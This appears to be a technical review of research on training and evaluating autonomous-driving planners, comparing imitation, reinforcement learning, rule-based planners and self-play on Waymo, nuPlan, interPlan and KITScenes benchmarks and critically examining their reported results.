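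### Combining reward with imitation

BC-SAC looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The reward term, on the left, is the policy's expected total discounted reward when driving in the simulator. The imitation term is the average log probability that the policy assigns to the recorded driver's actions, and λ sets the weight of this term. In ordinary scenes both terms guide the policy. If the car drifts into a state unlike any in the recordings, imitation gives little guidance and the reward dominates. The researchers alternated between imitation and RL updates, with one imitation update for every eight RL updates.

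The reward has only two parts, both penalties. The collision penalty is

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle. A car that passes a parked van with 0.4 meters to spare gets 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 at every step, and a car that leaves a meter or more gets zero. Contact costs 1 per step, whether it is a scrape or a head-on crash. The other penalty is for leaving the road:

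R_off-road = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

where e is the distance to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. A car 0.3 meters inside the edge has e = −0.3 and gets −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. The total reward is the sum of the two penalties. It has no terms for lanes, traffic lights, comfort or progress, because Lu and colleagues relied on imitation to teach those.

Both penalties start before the car collides with anything or leaves the road. The researchers compared them with a binary version that gives −1 for either failure and 0 otherwise, and the graded version led to fewer failures. Under the binary reward, a car that misses a van by 10 centimeters scores the same as one that misses it by three meters, so the policy learns nothing from a near miss. Failures were lowest at an intermediate imitation weight and rose when either imitation or reward dominated. The researchers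 used a tenth of the selected hard scenes for training in these comparisons.

The policy's planning horizon was probably short. The discount factor γ was 0.92 per step, so if the simulator ran at 15 steps a second, as the recordings did, a penalty one second ahead kept 29% of its value and one three seconds ahead about 2%. The policy would then have learned to slow down early, before any danger was visible, mostly from the recorded drivers.

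### Ranking scenes by difficulty

Lu and colleagues found hard scenes with a classifier from Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. Waymo routinely tests new versions of its planning software by letting them drive in simulations of recorded scenes, which produces many simulated accidents. The classifier learned from 5,600 scenes that ended in a collision or near miss and 80,000 that did not.

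Its input is a compressed description of the recording, derived from two overhead images, one showing the path of the recording car and the other showing the road and surrounding traffic. Its output is a score between 0 and 1 that ranks scenes. The score is not the probability of an accident, because the researchers removed most of the uneventful scenes from the training data. They trained it on the failures of several planners so that a high score would reflect a difficult scene and not a quirk of one planner.

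Lu and colleagues scored four million scenes and selected the hardest 10% and the hardest 1% as alternative training sets. They also set aside hard scenes for testing. A scene counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road at any point in its ten seconds.

### Separating the two gains

The table gives failure rates on the hardest 1% of test scenes, averaged over three training runs.

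| Policy | Trained on all scenes | Trained on the hardest 10% | Trained on the hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 9.74% | 5.79% | 7.66% |
| MGAIL | 7.28% | 4.21% | 4.24% |
| SAC (reward only) | 5.29% | 4.33% | 4.15% |
| BC-SAC | 3.72% | 2.59% | 3.61% |

Plain cloning trained on all the data failed in 9.74% of the hard scenes. Selecting harder training scenes cut this to 5.79%, a fall of 41%. Adding the reward while still training on all the data cut it to 3.72%, a fall of 62%. Doing both cut it to 2.59%, a fall of 73%. The two gains overlap, since scene selection cut the failure rate by almost four percentage points for cloning but only 1.1 for a policy that already had the reward. The reward had the larger effect either way, cutting the rate by 6.0 points on all the data and 3.2 on the selected scenes.

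The paper's main claim, a reduction in failures of "over 38%", applies only to BC-SAC compared with MGAIL when both train on the hardest tenth of scenes (2.59% against 4.21%). The paper also reports a 40% reduction for BC-SAC compared with SAC on the same training scenes, and the reduction compared with cloning is 55%. None of these percentages includes the benefit of choosing harder scenes, since both policies in each pair had it. The test set of hardest scenes held only about 1,200 scenes, so BC-SAC had about 31 failures and MGAIL about 51. MGAIL's rate also varied a good deal between training runs.

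The penalties account for only part of BC-SAC's gain over cloning. BC-SAC also drives in the simulator during training, so it experiences the results of its own errors, which cloning does not allow. MGAIL gets the same practice but no penalties. If its gain over cloning is attributed to practice, then practice accounts for about half of BC-SAC's 3.2-point gain on the selected scenes and about two fifths of its 6.0-point gain on all the data. This split is rough because the policies differed in other ways. For instance, the cloned policy chose from 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, while BC-SAC could choose any value within its limits.

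A later experiment relied even more on practice. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained models of the other road users in Waymo's simulations. They started with imitation, then used RL with a reward for staying close to the recorded path and an adjustable penalty for collisions. They scored the models on how closely their collision behavior matched the recordings, in which collisions are rare.

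| Training | Collision score (higher is better) | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.544 | 6.33 m |
| Imitation, then RL with no collision penalty | 0.834 | 2.41 m |
| Penalty of 2 | 0.863 | 2.44 m |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.844 | 2.84 m |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.831 | 3.06 m |

Most of the improvement came from practice at following the recorded path, without any collision penalty. A penalty of 2 helped a little more, and a penalty of 10 was slightly worse than none. Peng and colleagues suspect this is because the distance to the recorded path gives feedback at every step, while collisions are rare and give a noisy signal. RL without prior imitation had a collision score of only 0.239.

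### When hard scenes crowd out easy ones

Cloning got worse again when trained only on the hardest 1% of scenes. Its failure rate rose from 5.79% to 7.66% on the hardest test scenes and nearly doubled on ordinary traffic, from 3.64% to 6.85%. BC-SAC also got worse, but by much less. The hardest 1% contained only 40,000 training scenes, compared with 400,000 in the hardest 10%, so the cause could have been either the lack of data or the lack of easy scenes.

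Experiments by Bronstein and colleagues suggest that the choice of scenes matters more than their number, at least down to about half a million. They trained an imitation policy that combined MGAIL with cloning and had no reward for safety. Training on a random tenth of their five million scenes gave a collision rate of 1.50% in ordinary traffic, about the same as the 1.46% from the full set. Training on only the easiest tenth gave a rate of 4.15%. In a random sample of the data, about half of the scenes had no other road user in motion.

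Training on the hardest tenth of scenes lowered the collision rate to 1.23%. That policy did well on hard scenes but left its route or the road more often on easy ones. Training on the hardest 1% gave fewer collisions than random sampling but more failures overall, because the policy left its route and the road more often. The best compromise was a schedule that started by drawing equally from all difficulty levels and gradually shifted toward hard scenes, until the hardest tenth supplied about 36% of the training examples. This schedule reduced collisions by about 15% compared with training on everything, and the policy also followed its route better.

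Some of these experiments used importance weights to correct for the oversampling. In one set, Bronstein and colleagues sampled the hardest tenth at least 75% of the time. The collision rate was 1.06% without the correction, the lowest they reported. It rose to 1.47% with half the correction and 1.99% with the full correction, which was worse than random sampling. Milder oversampling showed the same pattern. An extra reweighting step brought one fully corrected version down to 1.16%, but the other fully corrected versions did no better than random sampling. So the benefit seems to have come mainly from the extra emphasis on hard scenes, which the correction removes. The very uneven weights may also have made training noisier.

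### What BC-SAC gave up

BC-SAC's advantage disappeared in ordinary traffic. The next table shows how policies trained on the hardest tenth of the training scenes performed on the full mix of test scenes. Progress is the distance traveled along the route as a share of the recorded driver's distance.

| Policy | Failures, all test scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 3.64% | 98.1% |
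| MGAIL | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.81% | 87.6% |

MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. When both trained on all scenes, the gap was larger, with MGAIL failing 2.48% of the time and BC-SAC 3.35%. BC-SAC also covered about 9 percentage points less of the route. Since the reward had no term for progress, only imitation discouraged the car from driving too slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small progress reward recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety, but a large one increased failures.

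After training on all scenes, the two policies with a reward, SAC and BC-SAC, failed more often on the full mix of scenes than on the hardest half. BC-SAC's failure rate was 3.35% on the full mix and 2.64% on the hardest half. Cloning and MGAIL failed less often on the full mix, as expected. The researchers don't explain why SAC and BC-SAC did the opposite, but the way they simulated traffic may be part of the reason. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so if a policy slowed down where the recorded driver had not, the car behind could drive into it. The paper shows an example of this happening to SAC at an intersection.

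Lu and colleagues also sorted a sample of 80 failures by cause, 40 for each of BC-SAC and MGAIL.

| Cause | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping an object while passing | 8 | 16 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaving the road | 2 | 8 |
| Running a red light | 1 | 2 |
| Entering a wrong lane or merging badly | 7 | 0 |
| Hit by a replayed road user | 15 | 6 |

The penalties reduced the failures they targeted. Clipping and leaving the road made up 24 of MGAIL's failures but 10 of BC-SAC's. In one scene where a pedestrian gets out of a double-parked car, MGAIL hits the pedestrian, while BC-SAC leaves enough room. But BC-SAC had seven bad-lane failures and MGAIL had none. The reward had no lane term, so only the imitation term discouraged a policy from swerving into another lane to avoid a penalty.

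The sample has equal numbers of failures from each policy, so it shows what kinds of failure each had but not how often each policy failed. Replayed road users caused 15 of BC-SAC's 40 failures. Excluding such failures for both policies and applying the remaining shares to the failure rates on the hardest scenes gives about 1.6% for BC-SAC and about 3.6% for MGAIL, which makes BC-SAC's rate 55% lower instead of 38%. This estimate is generous, because a car that brakes without reason in real traffic is partly to blame when another car hits it.

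### Hard scenes are not the same as rare ones

Lu and colleagues expected replay to matter less in short scenes and with a policy that stays close to human driving, but they left reactive traffic to future work. Bronstein and colleagues partly tested whether replay affected the curriculum results by letting a second learned policy control some of the other vehicles, in scenes with at least eight that it could take over. Collision rates barely changed from those with replay, at 1.47% for random sampling and 1.16% for one of the policies that trained on more hard scenes, so the advantage of harder scenes did not depend on replay. They did not test BC-SAC, which strayed further from the recordings. Self-play avoids replay because copies of a policy drive all the cars.

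The meaning of "hardest 1%" is a bigger limit on what the experiment can show about tail cases. Scenes last ten seconds, so a car would meet one of these about every 17 minutes, which is not very rare. Lu and colleagues also had no direct way to measure how unusual a scene was, so they used the score from a classifier that predicts accidents. A crowded intersection can be difficult but common, while an empty road covered in foam is strange but may be easy to drive on.

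More recent work treats these as separate properties. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each scene's value for training as a weighted sum of its risk, the model's uncertainty about it, and its distance from the scenes already in the training set. The Waymo classifier measures something close to risk. The experiment therefore tested harder versions of familiar scenes, mostly from the same city and recorded by the same fleet. It provides little evidence about new kinds of situation, although the reward would still apply in them.

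### Using RL to choose among imitated actions

BC-SAC trains one policy on both imitation and RL objectives, which can conflict. Cao and colleagues' near-accident system, H-REIL, instead uses imitation to learn a timid and an aggressive driving style, and uses RL only to switch between them. Hand-written rules, which set reaction times and willingness to take risks, generated most of the demonstrations for the two styles. The exception was a merging scenario, where a human driver provided the demonstrations.

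Cao and colleagues tested H-REIL in five scenarios, including a car that stops abruptly and one that drives on the wrong side of the road. In the more realistic of their two simulators, H-REIL collided about as rarely as the timid style and finished sooner. It had fewer collisions than a policy that switched styles at random, so the benefit came from learning when to switch. A policy cloned from a mixture of both styles didn't learn this. At an intersection with a hidden car, some of its runs were fast and risky and others were slow and safer. In a survey, 49 people also preferred H-REIL's merging to the alternatives. The main weakness is that the researchers designed all five scenarios by hand and tested H-REIL on the same types of scene it had trained on.

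Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea in *CIMRL* at Nuro, another self-driving company. An imitation model proposes several paths for the next few seconds. RL trains one network to estimate the future reward for each path and another to estimate its risk. If any paths have an estimated risk below a set limit, the car chooses among them for progress. Otherwise, a recovery policy chooses a path to reduce risk. Because risk is estimated separately, a large reward for progress can't cancel it out.

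On Waymax, a public simulator based on Waymo's recordings, CIMRL collided in 17% of scenes, compared with 41% when the car always followed the imitation model's most likely path. But it left the road in 22% of scenes, up from 14%. Booher and colleagues attribute the high rate to the imitation model, whose proposed paths can point off the road once the car's heading has drifted. SAC without proposed paths collided in 18% of scenes, so RL alone could achieve most of the reduction in collisions.

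Nuro also tested CIMRL on 30,000 difficult scenes of its own. The paper labels these results "real world", but they come from simulations. The scores seem to be relative to cloning, which has a score of 100 for both collisions and getting stuck. With paths from imitation alone, CIMRL scored 82 for collisions and 55 for getting stuck. Adding paths from a hand-written planner lowered the score for getting stuck to 17 but raised collisions to 88. Booher and colleagues say they later ran CIMRL policies on public roads, but they give no figures for those drives.

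### Combinations published in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that uses all of these methods. Waymo trains the driving policy in simulation with RL. A separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the company's real trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments and adds them to the training data, so the demonstrations no longer have to come from human drivers. Another layer of software checks each planned path before the car follows it.

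Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay of recorded traffic "insufficient" because the other cars ignore what the policy does. It describes reactive simulation, which addresses the main technical weakness of the 2022 experiment, as essential for RL. It also calls the checking layer a "hard backstop" that enforces physical limits and traffic laws, including rules that BC-SAC's reward left out. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't start again after a mistake. Neither of Waymo's posts breaks down how much of its safety record comes from demonstrations, rewards or the backstop.

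Research groups have mostly settled on imitation first and RL second, as Peng and colleagues did, but they disagree about how to connect the two. *AXE* (2026) trains a policy to imitate real driving logs, then uses RL in a simulator that ends the episode as soon as the car hits something or leaves the road. Ending the episode this way resembles the binary penalty that did worse in Lu and colleagues' comparison, but AXE's policy has already learned during imitation to predict whether a path will lead to a collision. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the imitation model's plan and uses RL to learn only corrections to it.

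*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that RL after imitation can make a policy drift away from good driving, sometimes leaving it worse than before. The researchers instead train with imitation and RL in parallel, using RL to search for improvements on the human path. Their examples of bad demonstrations include driving on the wrong side of the road and turning left against a traffic light. In test scenes where the human driver had scored poorly, the RL component improved the human's path, raising its average score from 50.0 to 60.8 out of 100. Compliance with traffic lights rose from 70% to 78%, but one measure of comfort fell.

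The computation RL requires is another reason to keep the RL stage small. *OPTED* (2026) notes that RL takes many steps of trial and error, and that the simulator has to render every step for a policy that drives from camera images. The method therefore uses a teacher that needs no images to provide the right action in the states the driving policy reaches, as DAgger does. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) focuses on moments when an expert had to take over from the policy. It first trains the policy to copy the expert's actions, then uses RL in reconstructions of the same scenes.

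Better examples alone can also improve driving substantially. *OpenLongTail* (2026) generates multi-camera recordings of unusual driving events and uses them for fine-tuning. In closed-loop tests on 53 such events, with two runs of each, fine-tuning raised the average driving score from 0.534 to 0.748, and the fine-tuned policy had no collisions. Even if all 106 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate in such events would still be about 3%, by the rule of three.

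## Rule-based and learned driving planners on unusual road scenes

The Waymo experiments compared learned policies with each other, mostly on harder versions of familiar scenes. With nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator, researchers can compare learned policies with a planner made entirely of hand-written rules. A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path after other software has located the road and everything on it. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset as 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with no night driving or heavy rain. Each test starts from a recorded moment, and the planner then drives for 15 seconds.

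The score for a scene is

(product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the other measures)

The multipliers are 1 if nothing goes wrong, but fall to 0.5 or 0 for causing a collision or driving in an oncoming lane, and to 0 for leaving the road or making too little progress. The other measures are averaged with weights of 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for speed limit and 2 for comfort. A car that breaks no rule but covers half the human driver's distance scores (5 + 2.5 + 4 + 2)/16, or 84%. A car that drives perfectly and then causes a serious crash scores 0, so the formula favors caution.

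### How PDM-Closed works

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built the planner PDM-Closed around the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following another car:

acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* a safety margin. Engineers choose the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ by hand. On an empty road the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the last term reaches 1 and a moving car brakes.

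PDM-Closed first searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route. It then runs the formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three positions: the center of the lane, a meter to the left and a meter to the right. This gives 15 candidate paths. The planner assumes all other road users keep their current speed and direction, simulates each path for four seconds, and scores the results for traffic rules, progress and comfort. It drives the path with the highest score, but makes an emergency stop if that path leads to a collision within two seconds. Like ACAS X, it compares scores for several actions, but it considers only 15 and no part of it learns from data.

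On Val14, a set of 1,118 ordinary nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in traffic that reacts to the car. Plain IDM scored 77 and the best learned planner 72. PDM-Closed's score fell to 89 without the sideways positions, to 88 with a single target speed, and to 86 when it ignored other road users' motion.

The learned planners learned by copying human drivers, and their small errors added up once they were driving. In one example, a network called PDM-Open began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road. PDM-Closed also had an advantage specific to the test, because it searches directly for a high test score. Its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, and it simulates its candidates with the same controller and vehicle model as the benchmark.

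Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that nuPlan's reactive traffic also follows IDM, which may be another advantage. This can't explain much of PDM-Closed's lead, because PDM-Closed scored 93 and the best learned planner scored 73 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements.

A version of PDM-Closed with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, but the learned component had no effect on how the car drove. It adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller does not use. The adjustment raised a separate score for predicting the human driver's path. When Dauner and colleagues let the component adjust the whole path, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

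### Eighty altered scenes

To test whether a score of 92 means that hand-written rules can handle nearly everything on the road, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first looked for difficult scenes within Val14. PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 of them. Twenty of these low scores came from simulation faults, such as a car being placed off the road at the start, and eight came from other cars behaving unrealistically. In 13 more scenes, the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were collisions with pedestrians who couldn't react or with cars that ignored a merging vehicle.

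The researchers therefore built the interPlan benchmark by altering recorded scenes. It has ten scenes of each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, a parked car to squeeze past, a parked car that forces the planner into the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. The jaywalkers start to cross as the car approaches, in places such as bus stops where a driver could expect them. At accident sites, the planner has to infer that the crashed vehicles will not move. All the planners had been trained or developed only on ordinary nuPlan scenes. Most interPlan scenes are new combinations of familiar things, since nuPlan contains cones, parked cars and pedestrians. The accident sites come closest to a new kind of situation, because recordings rarely or never contain crashed cars.

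| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Accident sites | Jaywalkers | Lane changes | Reached goal lane | No collision in lane-change scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 0 | 48 | 62 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 31 | 0 | 66 | 61 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM + MOBIL (rules) | 75 | 31 | 0 | 66 | 54 | 52% | 80% |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 18 | 44 | 37 | 33% | 93% |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 25 | 0 | 56 | 28 | 40% | 43% |
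| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 0 | 48 | 14 | 30% | 87% |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 17% | 67% |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30% | 47% |

The rule-based planner PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42 on unusual road scenes but still came first. The best learned planners scored 25. Every planner except DTPP scored zero at accident sites. DTPP uses a learned cost function to choose among sampled paths. In one scene, it changed lanes before reaching the wreck, while PDM-Closed stopped behind the wreck.

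Some of the successes were accidental. PDM-Open passed a parked car in one overtaking scene because it failed to follow a bend, and it doesn't account for other vehicles. PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM with jaywalkers. Hallgarten and colleagues say this is because it compares speeds over only two seconds, although the original PDM-Closed paper describes four-second simulations. In one scene it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting for them to cross.

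### Credit for staying in the lane

PDM-Closed has no rule for changing lanes, so it did not reach the goal lane in any of the 30 lane-change scenes. It still averaged 62, because a planner that misses a required lane change loses only part of the weighted average, while one that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for the scene. PDM-Closed kept the rest of the points because it stayed on the road and hit nothing. Its score was 62 at all three traffic densities, as expected if it lost the same points every time for staying in its lane.

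These scenes supplied more than half of PDM-Closed's total. On the other five kinds it averaged 30, against 23 for PDM-Open and 18 for DTPP, so it still leads without them. Plain IDM averaged only 13 on those five kinds, all from jaywalker scenes, so it leads the learned planners only because it got credit for lane changes it didn't make. If a missed goal lane counted as zero, PDM-Closed's overall score would be about 19.

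Partial credit is reasonable for many of these scenes. Missing a turn delays the trip by a few minutes, and a car that can't find a gap in dense traffic should stay where it is. MOBIL, a hand-written rule for deciding when a lane change is safe, got IDM into the goal lane 52% of the time but caused collisions in some scenes, partly because it relied on cars approaching from behind to brake. But a planner that judged a lane change too dangerous gets the same score as one that is unable to change lanes.

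Newer learned planners have caught up on nuPlan more than on interPlan. In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that their planner averaged 85.6 across six nuPlan tests, compared with 84.5 for PDM-Closed, but scored only 38 on interPlan. Their planner also filters out paths that leave the road or lead to an immediate collision. Two other learned planners, FlowDrive and Diffusion Planner, scored 37 and 25 in the same interPlan tests. Illustrations in *RAPiD* (2026) show Diffusion Planner steering around a construction zone but passing dangerously close to the workers. According to *SAH-Drive* (2025), STR2, a larger model trained on more data, was only slightly better than PDM-Closed on interPlan because nuPlan lacks rare scenes.

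### Does the traffic favor the rules?

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, argue that nuPlan's simulated traffic makes rule-based planners look better than they are. Cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) stay in the center of their lane and respond only to the vehicle ahead, so at a junction one may drive into another car's path. nuPlan-R uses a learned traffic model to control the vehicles most likely to interact with the planner's car, while the rest replay their recorded movements. The researchers tested the same planners in both IDM and nuPlan-R traffic.

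| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |

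The rule-based scores fell and most of the learned ones rose, with RasterModel as an exception. PDM-Closed kept its lead on random scenes but lost it on the hard ones. The hard scenes were a poor choice for comparing score levels, though, because they were selected because PDM-Closed had failed in them, according to *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026). This selection can't explain why PDM-Closed dropped by a further eight points when the traffic changed. If anything, a planner should score somewhat better on a second try at scenes chosen because it did badly in them.

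The human driver's recorded path, replayed unchanged, scored 76 on random scenes in IDM traffic and 94 in the learned traffic. The learned traffic is evidently much closer to the recordings, so planners that imitate the recordings face less distribution shift. This explains the size of the learned planners' gain better than improved interaction does. The learned traffic is also a better test of ordinary driving, where real traffic resembles the recordings too. The results provide little evidence about accident sites, because Peng, Yao and colleagues did not test the planners on interPlan's altered scenes.

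Most of PDM-Closed's disadvantage on the hard scenes also came from shortfalls less serious than disasters. In the learned traffic, it avoided a score of zero in 81% of the hard scenes, compared with 79% for PlanTF. But it did acceptably on every core measure, including comfort and efficiency, in only 47%, compared with 67% for PlanTF.

### Adding the missing rules

If PDM-Closed failed on interPlan because it couldn't change lanes, more rules might fix the problem. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with RAD, an extension of PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed fixes its possible routes at the start of a scene, while RAD searches for new ones at every step and includes neighboring lanes, even those with oncoming traffic. RAD also penalizes the remaining distance to the goal. When something blocks the road, it reduces the penalties for driving in the wrong direction or leaving the marked driving area. Hand-written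 rules in deployed robotaxis may need similar exceptions.

RAD scored 72 on interPlan, 30 points more than PDM-Closed. Ghosh and colleagues combined it with LAD, a planner built on a small language model. LAD scored 40 alone, and the combination scored 74, two points more than RAD alone. They describe the language model's contribution as more pronounced on interPlan than on nuPlan's hard scenes, but the gain is smaller than the number of points two scenes contribute to the score.

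RAD's gain comes from demonstrations as well as rules. Its candidate paths include typical maneuvers extracted from human driving in nuPlan's training data, and the rules choose among the candidates. On interPlan scenes outside the benchmark, a version of RAD without the distance-to-goal cost or the relaxed penalties scored 84.3. Adding the cost raised this to 90.2, and relaxing the penalties raised it to 93.0. The researchers did not remove lane changes and human maneuvers separately on these scenes, so the 30 points can't be divided between them.

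Most of LAD's improvement over PlanTF, the imitation planner it builds on, came from better input. On nuPlan's hard scenes, adding cones, barriers and other static objects to the planner's input raised its score from 59.7 to 68.5. Two kinds of training on text about driving later raised it from 68.9 to 70.8.

interPlan was a test of unforeseen situations for PDM-Closed, but not for RAD, whose designers knew which kinds of scenes it contained. Ghosh and colleagues reject the idea that RAD is overfitted, because it scored 92.3 on Val14, about the same as PDM-Closed. (They give PDM-Closed's Val14 score as 92.1 in one place and 93.2 in another.) This shows that the new rules didn't harm ordinary driving. Whether they help with a blocked road that looks nothing like interPlan's is a separate matter, and would require scenes that the designers had not seen.

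### What ten scenes of each kind can show

One scene can change a planner's score for that type of scene by ten points and its overall score by 1.25. DTPP's score of 18 at accident sites is equivalent to about two good runs. Suppose a planner scores 84 in half of the 80 scenes and zero in the others, for an average of 42. The standard error is 42/√80, or about 4.7 points, so if the scenes were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 33 to 51. PDM-Closed's fall from 92 and RAD's 30-point gain are much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 72 and 74 could easily be. A planner that passed all ten accident scenes could still fail in as many as 26% of similar ones.

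Researchers chose interPlan's eight kinds of scene rather than sampling them at random, and gave them equal weight, so the average doesn't estimate how often a car would fail on real roads. Planners also receive the exact positions of all objects, so they don't have to recognize a wreck from camera images. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds scenes with jaywalkers and yielding, but creates them with interPlan's configuration tool, so they have the same limitations. interPlan is best at revealing that a planner lacks an ability altogether, such as changing lanes, since a few scenes are enough to show this.

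### Reasoning models on real rare scenes

The KITScenes LongTail dataset uses real recordings instead of artificial scenes. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 nine-second scenes in southwestern Germany, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking above 100 km/h. They used 400 of them to compare standard driving models with reasoning models, which describe the scene and their planned actions in text before choosing a path. None of the models had trained on the dataset.

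Each model proposes a five-second path. The path earns up to 10 points if it resembles the expert's, up to 7 if it makes the right maneuver at the wrong speed, and up to 4 if it makes a reasonable maneuver but ignores the instruction. A path that resembles a crash scores 0, and one that resembles none of the reference paths scores at most 3.5.

| Model | Average score | Score without written reasoning |
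|---|---|---|
| Epona (standard) | 2.74 | – |
| UniAD (standard) | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD (standard) | 3.52 | – |
| AutoVLA (reasoning) | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL (reasoning) | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (reasoning) | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 (reasoning) | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenes. Three of the four did, but AutoVLA scored below both UniAD and DMAD, and on average its paths ended up about twice as far from the expert's as UniAD's did. Removing the written reasoning hardly changed any model's score, and three of the four improved slightly, so producing this text at test time doesn't explain the Alpamayo models' lead. Training on such text, their other training data, or their design may have helped them, but the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

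General-purpose models provide better evidence that knowledge from outside driving is useful. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash had no driving-specific training, but scored 4.05 and 4.18 from a single front-camera image, the car's past path and an instruction. Both scored higher than all of the standard driving models, which fits Liu and Feng's suggestion that large pretrained models could supply background knowledge.

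All these scores are for proposed paths that no car drove, so they don't show whether a model could recover from its own errors. On nuPlan, PDM-Open predicted human paths best but was among the worst at driving. The KITScenes score is a better guide because it accepts several maneuvers. In a separate simulator, its correlation with closed-loop driving scores was 0.59, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

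The driving that the models described in text was often better than the paths they produced. When Wagner and colleagues extracted the steering and acceleration from the text and passed them to a simple vehicle model, eight of ten models improved on KITScenes, and AutoVLA rose from 3.13 to 3.90. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose own paths were better than the ones they described. Following the text lowered Alpamayo 2's score from 5.06 to 4.69. Hallgarten and colleagues had earlier found something similar on interPlan. Language models that wrote out the car's path point by point scored 22 at best. When a language model only chose a maneuver, such as merging left or overtaking, and PDM-Closed carried it out, the best score was 53.

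## Driving policies trained by self-play, with and without human examples

Self-play replaces recorded traffic with copies of the policy. Many copies drive on the same simulated roads, each toward its own destination, and RL improves the shared policy using all of their experience. At first the copies act almost at random, so they crash constantly, and the policy gets far more practice at avoiding collisions than recordings could provide. Dangerous situations become rarer as the copies improve, so designers who want the policy to keep practicing have to reintroduce some.

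### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometers

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple by self-play, without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. The run costs under $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million km. The roads come from eight synthetic maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants.

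The policy learned to handle difficult traffic situations even though nobody scripted them. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided crashing, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them reliably got through.

The reward has nine terms. The main ones are:

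| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with w between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w, with w between 0 and 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −w, with w between 0 and 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or turning too sharply | Up to −0.1 per limit exceeded, at every step |

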